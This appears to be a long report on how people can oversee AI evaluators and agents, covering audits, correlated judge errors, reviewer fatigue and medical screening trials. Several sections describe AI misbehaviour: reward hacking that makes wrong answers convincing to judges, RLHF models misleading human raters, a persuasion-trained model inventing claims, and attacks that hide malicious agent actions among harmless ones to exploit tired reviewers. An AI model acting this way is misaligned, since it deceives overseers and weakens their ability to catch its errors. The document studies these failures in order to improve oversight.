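Each rejection gives less information than a full answer. To match the precision of n full answers, the developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, replacing 100 full answers takes about 386 rejections with four options and about 1,243 with ten. When the specialist confirms an answer, the developer has a full answer, and Yin and colleagues show how to combine confirmations with rejections.

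The developer has to choose the specialist at random. If the developer always asked the specialist in the field of the AI's answer, every rejection would be a rejection of that answer, and q would be zero. Asking that specialist may be simpler for checking a single AI, because the share of confirmed answers is then the AI's accuracy. But if the developer chooses specialists at random, it can reuse their replies for any number of AI systems. Yin and colleagues, for example, used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents.

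The method measures accuracy across many questions but usually doesn't determine the answer to any particular one. It can settle a near tie if only two answers remain plausible and a specialist can rule one out. It assumes that specialists are right about their own fields and that the possible answers divide neatly among them.

### When the parts still need judgment

AI safety research rarely divides so neatly. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. People would then have to judge an overall safety assessment based on many studies. When work is too large for one person to check, the usual proposal is to break it into smaller questions.

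Some of the smaller questions would still require judgment. For example, a researcher might train a model to behave deceptively and then test a method of detecting the deception. Someone has to decide how far the result applies to a different, more capable AI, and experts may reasonably disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the work is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

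Combining the answers is a separate problem, because their errors may be related. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a danger. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they would all miss the danger if the assumption were false, the chance is at least 10%. AI agents with the same training could easily share such an assumption, and so could the people who review them.

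If each expert checks only one study, they might all miss an error that the studies share, so at least one expert needs to look at what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human science also contains shared errors and that repeated testing usually corrects them, but they worry that a developer might release a dangerous AI before the correction comes. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

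### Knowledge, a value decision or a tie-break

The way experts disagree is a guide to what a case needs:

| What happens | What the case probably needs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One expert points out a detail and the others accept it | Knowledge | Ask a specialist, run a test or look for missing evidence |
| Experts accept the same facts but weigh them differently | A value decision | Ask whoever is responsible for the scoring guide |
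| Experts would accept either verdict, and neither mistake would cost much | A tie-break | Draw lots |
| Experts can't tell, and one mistake would be much worse | Caution | Take the safer option while gathering evidence |

A developer can look for these signs by asking each expert to give a reason and to say whether the opposite verdict would also be acceptable. NeurIPS does something similar by letting senior reviewers mark a decision as one that could move up or down. In 2021, counting a marked decision as agreeing with the neighbouring one reduced the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The marks therefore accounted for about three in ten disagreements, fewer than reviewers later described as borderline.

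Agreement within one group is a less reliable sign. For 24 of the disputed NeurIPS papers, each committee was unanimous, yet the two reached opposite decisions. Before adding experts to the review process, a developer could give a small sample of each type of case to two separate panels. If the panels keep reaching different conclusions after discussion, experts are unlikely to settle such cases until someone clarifies the standard.

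## Which errors are missed when only uncertain cases are reviewed?

If a developer sends people only the cases on which an AI evaluator is unsure, their votes, debates and expert reviews can't correct the errors it makes with high confidence. This is the main objection to concentrating oversight on near ties, though it would matter little if confident errors were few.

### Errors above the threshold

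The fact-checking accuracies that Jain and colleagues reported make it possible to estimate the number of confident errors in their experiment:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or below | 280 | About 111 | 39.5% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | About 125 | 7.6% |
| All | 1,918 | About 236 | 12.3% |

More than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that the routing rule would not have sent to a person. These error counts are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself.

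The usual argument against looking for errors in confident cases is that they take more work to find. A reviewer would encounter an AI error in about two of every five low-confidence sentences, but in one of every thirteen others. If every error does the same damage and the reviewer always recognises it, reviewing a low-confidence sentence is about five times as valuable. Reviewing the others would be more valuable only if their errors did, on average, more than five times as much damage.

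Replacing the AI's verdicts with those of the people in this experiment would also have lowered accuracy above the threshold. By the same arithmetic, their majority verdict was right on about 82% of those sentences and the AI on about 92%, so the replacement would have reduced the number of correct answers by more than 160. Reviewing confident cases therefore requires better reviewers or a different purpose.

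*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) divides 100 cases by whether human annotators, rather than a model, felt sure. Five models made 61 errors in total, 24 of them in the 79 cases that the annotators found clear. GPT-5-mini made 8 of its 15 errors in those clear cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 made only 4 of its 14 there.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers were studying confident errors long before language models became common. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), called them "unknown unknowns", because nothing in the model's output suggests a problem. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Because colour alone separates the two groups, the model doesn't learn to use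 the shape of the nose, which would have given the right answer, and it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

If a model has wrongly learned to classify animals by colour, uncertainty sampling won't correct the mistake. People would label animals of intermediate colour, which would refine the colour rule, but never the white dogs that show the rule is wrong.

A language model's stated confidence can be just as misleading. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments, and their confidence did not distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Human ratings of each prediction's difficulty or feasibility did track the models' accuracy. On unfamiliar material, a developer might therefore choose cases for review better by using people's judgments of difficulty than the model's stated confidence.

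### Errors that models share

Before accepting a confident verdict, a developer could check whether a second model agrees. As with ladders of judges, this works badly if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

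Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the average correlation between its members' errors. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

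effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6 (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on about 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, seems a natural remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it by measuring how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

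share of false claims that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The following example uses two correlations from their experiments, 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different ones:

| False claims each model accepts | Correlation of errors | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 7% | 0.36 | 2.8% |

Here, switching to a different family prevents fewer shared errors than reducing each model's error rate from 10% to 7%. The measured benefit was also small. Gorbett and colleagues obtained those correlations using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal state. With these classifiers, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

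People are a more independent check on a model than a second model is. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. So a person can sometimes catch an error that a second model would miss, even if the second model is more accurate overall.

### Outputs trained to win approval

Reward hacking can also lead an evaluator to accept errors it would otherwise have rejected, because a model gets the same reward for making a bad answer convincing as for giving a better one.

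Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The answer format left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after.

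Other judges that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. A Llama model's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%. A developer who sent people only the answers on which these judges disagreed would have missed that entire 55%.

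The judge's acceptance rate can exceed a model's true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model with 90% accuracy can be overrated by at most 10 percentage points. When Zhou let the models reason, their accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the difference between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was 9 to 13 points.

The best remedy in these experiments was to make the judge commit to its own answer before considering the one under review. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. A judge that follows this procedure accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so the method needs a judge that can solve the problem, and it still misses errors that the judge shares.

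Evidence about human evaluators is more disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people with a few minutes per case accepted wrong answers about a story 24 percentage points more often, and wrong programs 18 points more often, after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training barely made the models more accurate.

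Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) found serious faults in that training setup. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model wasn't given the story at all. When they corrected this in one of the settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the apparent reward gaming disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original result may therefore apply more to training in which nobody can check the answer than to ordinary training.

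Later work does find approval and misleading language rising together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after training on human feedback, a large increase. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also made more unverified claims and used more weasel words, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model was rewarded only for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, it invented more than six claims per game, up from about one.

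Reviewing only uncertain cases misses errors that people find convincing. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who refers only doubtful cases to an expert would therefore accept some of the worst mistakes. A system that can predict which of its outputs people will review could also behave differently on the rest.

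### What a random audit measures

In a random audit, people review cases drawn by chance, whatever the evaluator's confidence, mainly to learn how often the evaluator is wrong. Targeted review can't show that. Jain and colleagues found an overall error rate of 12.3%. If they had known only about the 280 low-confidence sentences, they could have taken the 39.5% error rate there as typical, or assumed that all the other verdicts were right and put the overall rate at 5.8%.

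A random audit gives every case the same chance of selection, so on average the error rate in the sample equals the rate in the whole collection. Auditing 300 of the 1,638 high-confidence sentences this way would find, on average, about 23 errors, with a margin of about 3 percentage points either way on the error rate. That is precise enough to show that the high-confidence sentences contain a serious number of errors.

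Finding no errors is informative too. If a share p of all verdicts is wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the statisticians' "rule of three":

upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, the overall error rate is probably below about 1%. The same result from 300 near ties, or from 300 cases that a developer picked by hand, can't be used to estimate the error rate in the remaining cases.

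A developer doesn't have to keep the audit separate from targeted review. Each reviewed case can count for more or less according to how likely it was to be selected:

estimated number of errors = sum of 1/(chance of selection) over all the errors found

Suppose people review all 280 low-confidence sentences and a random tenth of the others, which adds 164 sentences. They find 111 errors in the first group and 13 in the second. Each error in the second group counts ten times, because only a tenth of those sentences were reviewed. The estimate is therefore 111 + 130 = 241 errors, or 12.6% of all the sentences, which is close to the true rate. Without this weighting, 124 errors in 444 reviews would suggest a rate of 28%.

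The calculation works only if every case has some chance of being reviewed and the developer knows that chance. A strict confidence threshold gives confident cases no chance of review, and no weighting can correct for that. Very small chances cause a milder problem, which is that the estimate varies widely between audits. If the developer reviews one confident case in a thousand, each error found there adds a thousand to the estimated number of errors.

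The auditors also have to be accurate. Suppose they judge 82% of the high-confidence sentences correctly, as the human majority did, and are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. They would disagree with the AI on about 23% of those sentences, mostly because of their own mistakes, and the developer would conclude that the AI was wrong three times as often as it was. An audit therefore needs reviewers closer in quality to the specially trained raters who supplied the correct labels. They should also judge each case before seeing the AI's verdict, so that they don't copy its mistakes.

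If a model has learned to produce convincing errors, even good reviewers may approve them. Zhou avoided this problem by comparing each answer with a known solution that neither the judge nor the training process used. Few real tasks have a known solution, but an auditor may be able to run a program on new tests, trace a quotation to its source or repeat a calculation. These checks provide better evidence than a second opinion on how good the output looks.

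### Rare and severe failures

Random audits are poor at finding rare events. The table shows what an audit can rule out when it finds no errors, and how likely it is to include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases:

| Cases audited | Upper limit if none is wrong | Chance of including the rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If a system produces a million outputs a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs still happens 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if the failure is a badly worded answer, but not if it is an AI agent deleting a customer's records. An audit that found no failures in 300 cases would be very little evidence that such deletions are not happening at this rate.

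An overall error rate can also hide a failure that affects one type of case. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an AI judge supplying the reward. The strictest version of one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rated Rome 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, and so rejected it. Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before.

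Neither its accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem. Other judges didn't help much, because they doubted the same answers. Training with the majority vote of five judges produced a similar loss. If questions about former capitals were as common among new questions as in the training set, a random audit of 300 would include about seven of them. Auditors would probably notice the pattern only if they sorted the results by question type.

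To find rare failures, a developer has to search for them. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search based on the idea that confident errors cluster, as the white dogs do. Their program divides the confident cases into groups with similar features and confidence, and a person checks one case from each group. The program then repeatedly picks the group with the highest

priority = average value of the checks so far + a bonus for uncertainty about that average

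A check is worth more if it exposes an error and less if it is expensive. The search gives a larger bonus to groups with few checks, so it doesn't settle too early on the first group that yields an error. The method depends on features that distinguish the groups. If nothing in the data separates white dogs from cats, for example, the search does no better than picking cases at random.

Attenberg and colleagues asked people to submit cases they expected the model to get wrong, and paid them more for larger failures. This can uncover types of input that are missing from the developer's own data, which a random audit or a search through existing cases could not find.

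Simple rules can find confident errors with less effort. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied them to a system that detects objects in video. One rule flags objects that disappear and then return within a few frames. The rules caught errors at up to the 94th percentile of the system's confidence, which a method based on uncertainty would have missed.

Gorbett and colleagues used a similar check on language models. They presented each claim along with its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check can reveal an error without anyone knowing the correct answer. It misses errors when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. To catch those, the researchers trained a detector on the models' internal states. Its AUROC was up to 0.82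 on the kind of material it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. The detector is therefore likely to be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where confident errors are a particular risk.

None of these searches can measure the overall error rate, because they target cases where errors are likely. They work best alongside a random audit, which can find the first example of a problem nobody had thought to look for.

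## How should a limited number of reviews be divided?

Reviews of near ties, random audits and searches for rare failures all use the same people's time. If a developer has 100 reviews to assign, each one spent on a near tie leaves one fewer for checking confident verdicts. The best division depends on how accurate reviewers are on each type of case. Their accuracy can fall as the workload grows, and it can change when they learn that a machine was unsure.

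### How much can one reviewer handle?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a guard, a program that lets some of a coding agent's actions go ahead and holds others until a person approves them. Turan labelled 125 actions as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. Most were deliberately hard to classify, such as a harmless command that looks destructive. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard held every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

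The penalty was 50 for allowing a forbidden action, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for sending a reviewer a safe one. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by holding nearly all the safe ones too. This result depends heavily on the penalties. If an action must be either safe or forbidden, escalating it carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, and allowing it carries an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it is forbidden. Escalation therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever that probability is above 2%.

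The penalties also assume that reviewers decide every escalated case correctly. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

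The three simulated reviewers agreed moderately, with a κ of 0.52. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, for example, a κ of 0.52 means pairs of reviewers agree about 71% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. No people took part, so the κ partly reflects how Turan described the roles, and real engineers could agree much more or much less.

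Turan also simulated fatigue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who can handle 25 cases before tiring would reach that minimum after 65. The table shows the results for three levels of capacity:

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
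|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, because the simulated reviewer was too tired to catch the dangerous actions that came late. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The reviewer also never rests in the simulation.

An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation with a capacity of 25, one guard escalated 88% of routine actions, and the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The more selective guard would also let through more of the dangerous actions without review, so it is safer only if it still escalates the malicious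 one.

### Fatigue and loss of skill in practice

People who approve many requests can stop reading them closely, which engineers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both describe it as a core vulnerability. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

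Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, a software website that described the results, people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because people missed about five in six even at the start. With a shorter queue, they would still have blocked far fewer than the classifier.

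Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often. If users read plans more carefully, a developer could get more from reviewing one plan than from approving dozens of individual requests. But an agent's later actions can differ from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions.

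Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also makes people worse at oversight over time. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators have when they need to take over. Their argument is based on studies from several fields, and they don't measure how quickly people who review AI outputs lose skill. But the concern seems especially relevant to reviewing only near ties, because reviewers would rarely see ordinary outputs and often wouldn't learn whether their verdicts were right.

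*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. If review requests exceed that maximum, the developer should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors would also give reviewers some practice, but may be easier to spot than real ones.

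Reviewers need more than time. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists three other conditions: reviewers must know the system, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice.

### Telling reviewers that the machine was unsure

Developers often estimate the benefit of routing by combining verdicts that people and machines gave separately. This assumes that people judge a case the same way whether or not they know a machine has passed it to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, with 198 people and photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each person looked at 80 photographs and said whether each contained an animal. An AI model had been unsure about all 80, and the researchers chose them so that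 the model was right on exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time without any information about the model. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when the researchers told them that the model had deferred, but not what it had predicted. People may have concentrated harder because they expected a difficult photograph. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the prediction and it was wrong, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

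People also tended to struggle with the same photographs as the model. Without seeing its prediction, they correctly classified about 66% of the photographs it had got right and about 51% of those it had got wrong. The reviews could therefore correct only about half of the model's errors, and some of those corrections were probably lucky guesses.

A notice of deferral had a less helpful effect on doctors and other clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with severe breathing problems, based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. For some conditions, clinicians in one group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a prediction that was usually wrong. Clinicians in another group saw all the predictions.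 The table covers the conditions for which the first group saw the message:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions with a visible prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

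Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases, or on hard cases without a label, can therefore be a poor estimate of their accuracy on cases a machine has passed to them. A developer needs to measure accuracy on those cases in the actual workflow and count missed problems and false alarms separately.

Reviewers may also fail to notice that a machine has become unreliable. In *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the technology writer Mark Neely describes a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They must have often overridden the AI, since following it every time would have left them with no correct answers by the end. But only 12.5% of them said without prompting that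 the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

Some of the physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is often proposed to stop people from copying a machine's mistakes, but it didn't improve performance. In the last stage, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that the trial covered one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do. Recording a reviewer's first verdict can still help an audit, because the developer can use that verdict without letting the reviewer change it.

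### Dividing 100 reviews among 1,000 cases

Suppose that a machine has given 1,000 verdicts and a developer can afford to have people review 100 of them. The number of reviews is fixed, so the gain from each one is the loss from a wrong verdict multiplied by the reviewer's advantage in accuracy over the machine. The cases fall into three invented groups:

| Group | Cases | Loss if wrong | Machine right | Reviewer right | Gain per review |
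|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near ties, low stakes | 150 | 1 | 50% | 55% | 0.05 |
| B: near ties, high stakes | 50 | 20 | 60% | 75% | 3 |
| C: confident verdicts | 800 | 20 | 92% | 95% | 0.6 |

A review in group B is worth five times as much as one in group C and 60 times as much as one in group A. The next table compares several ways of dividing the 100 reviews. The last column shows what happens to each division if reviewers are right on only 55% of group B:

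| How the developer chooses cases | A | B | C | Expected loss avoided | If reviewers are right on 55% of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| At random from all cases | 15 | 5 | 80 | 64 | 44 |
| At random from the near ties | 75 | 25 | 0 | 79 | −21 |
| Largest expected gain first | 0 | 50 | 50 | 180 | −20 |
| Largest expected gain first, after ten random audits | 1.5 | 50 | 48.5 | 179 | −21 |

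A strict ranking by uncertainty does worst, because it uses every review on group A, where the machine is least confident but little is at stake. Choosing at random from the near ties does slightly better than choosing at random from all the cases. Ranking by expected gain avoids more than twice as much loss as either random method, and it gives half of the reviews to confident verdicts. To rank this way, the developer has to tell group A from group B, and can't do so from the machine's confidence.

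Ten random audits reduce the expected saving by only about 1. On average, eight of the ten fall in group C, where the developer already planned to review cases, and half a case falls in group B. The reduction comes entirely from the one or two audits in group A.

Even the best division avoids only 180 of a total expected loss of 1,755. Most of that loss, 1,280, is in group C, where there are many cases and reviewers are only slightly better than the machine. Raising the machine's accuracy on group C from 92% to 93% would avoid 160, almost as much as all the reviews. Reviews that also provide training data can therefore reduce the loss by much more than their corrections alone.

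### When the estimates are wrong

The ranking depends on how accurate reviewers are on the hard cases, which is also difficult to measure. The machine is right on 60% of group B. If reviewers are right on only 55%, each review there increases the expected loss by 1, and the division that looked best is worse than having no reviews. The developer should then move all 100 reviews to group C, which would avoid a loss of 60.

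A review is equally useful in either group when reviewers are right on 63% of group B cases. Testing reviewers on 100 group B cases with known answers would measure their accuracy to within about 9 percentage points, enough to distinguish 63% from 75% fairly reliably. But known answers may be hard to get for near ties.

Reviews also take different amounts of time. If the limit is hours of work rather than number of cases, the developer should rank cases by expected gain per hour. A group B case that takes more than five times as long to review as a group C case is then the worse choice, even though its expected gain is larger.

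Fatigue can make it better to do fewer reviews. Reviewing only the 50 cases in group B would avoid a loss of 150, and adding 50 from group C would raise this to 180. But if the larger workload lowered the reviewer's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on all 100 cases, it would cancel the gain of 30, because a point of accuracy is worth the same in both groups. If reviewers tire gradually, they should review group B first, so that any loss of accuracy falls mainly on the cases where they add least.

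Random audits help the developer correct the estimates for group C. The developer can learn little from ten audited cases, but 30 batches of this size would provide 300, including about 240 from group C. That is enough to check whether the machine is right on 92% of group C. If it were right on less than 80%, and reviewers were still right on 95%, a review in group C would be worth more than one in group B.

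### A large trial in breast screening

Swedish doctors have tested a similar division of effort in the country's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each examination.

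The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score, and for examinations with scores of 8 or more they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

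*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detection results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) later reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a woman's normal screening result and before her next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

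| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported procedure reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. Any increase was probably smaller than the 20% the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

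The interval cancers provide a check on the whole procedure because doctors diagnosed them later, whatever score the AI had given. The count therefore includes cancers among women whom the AI had confidently rated as low risk. AI developers often have no comparable way to learn later that an approved output was wrong.

The scores were very good at showing where a second reading might help. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gave these figures for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

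| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

They cite an earlier estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. A second reading can hardly find that many where cancer is as rare as it was among women with scores of 1 to 7.

MASAI ranked examinations by cancer risk, not by the AI's uncertainty. The two rankings would have overlapped a good deal, because cancer is so rare that the examinations closest to even odds are also among those with the highest risk. They differ when the AI is nearly certain that a woman has cancer. MASAI had two radiologists read such examinations, but a rule based on uncertainty would give them no extra attention.

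Researchers in the Netherlands tested a rule based on uncertainty. The AI would decide alone whether to recall a woman when it was confident, and two radiologists would read the remaining examinations. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that this would have reduced radiologists' work by 38% on more than 41,000 past mammograms. According to Healthcare in Europe, it would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, similar to the rates when two radiologists read everything. Because these results were calculated from old records, they don't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the uncertain examinations.

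MASAI's results also support keeping people involved when a machine is confident of a problem. The AI flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 the radiologists recalled in total.

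Two features of the trial limit what AI developers can conclude from it. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't support leaving most outputs unread. The AI also showed radiologists the risk scores and suspicious areas, as well as dividing the work. The researchers included this information because they expected radiologists to look harder at high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effect of showing this information from the effect of adding a second reader.

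### Letting the agent decide when to ask

In these examples, a developer or a separate program decides which cases people review. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes an arrangement in which an AI agent shares that decision with a human overseer. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks for oversight, and at the same time the overseer either trusts the agent or prepares to check it. The overseer can change or stop the action only if the agent has asked for oversight and the overseer has chosen to check.

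Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone more often can't make the person worse off by doing so. The main condition is that the agent's and the person's payoffs share a common part, and any change either of them makes affects their own payoff and the common part by the same amount. A change that benefits the agent then raises the common part, which is also part of the person's payoff. The proof also assumes something about the burden of asking. Developers would have to design the rewards to meet these conditions.

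They also prove that, if both players receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and for the effort of asking and checking, there is a safe pair of strategies that uses the least oversight. Neither player could do better by being the only one to switch to another safe strategy.

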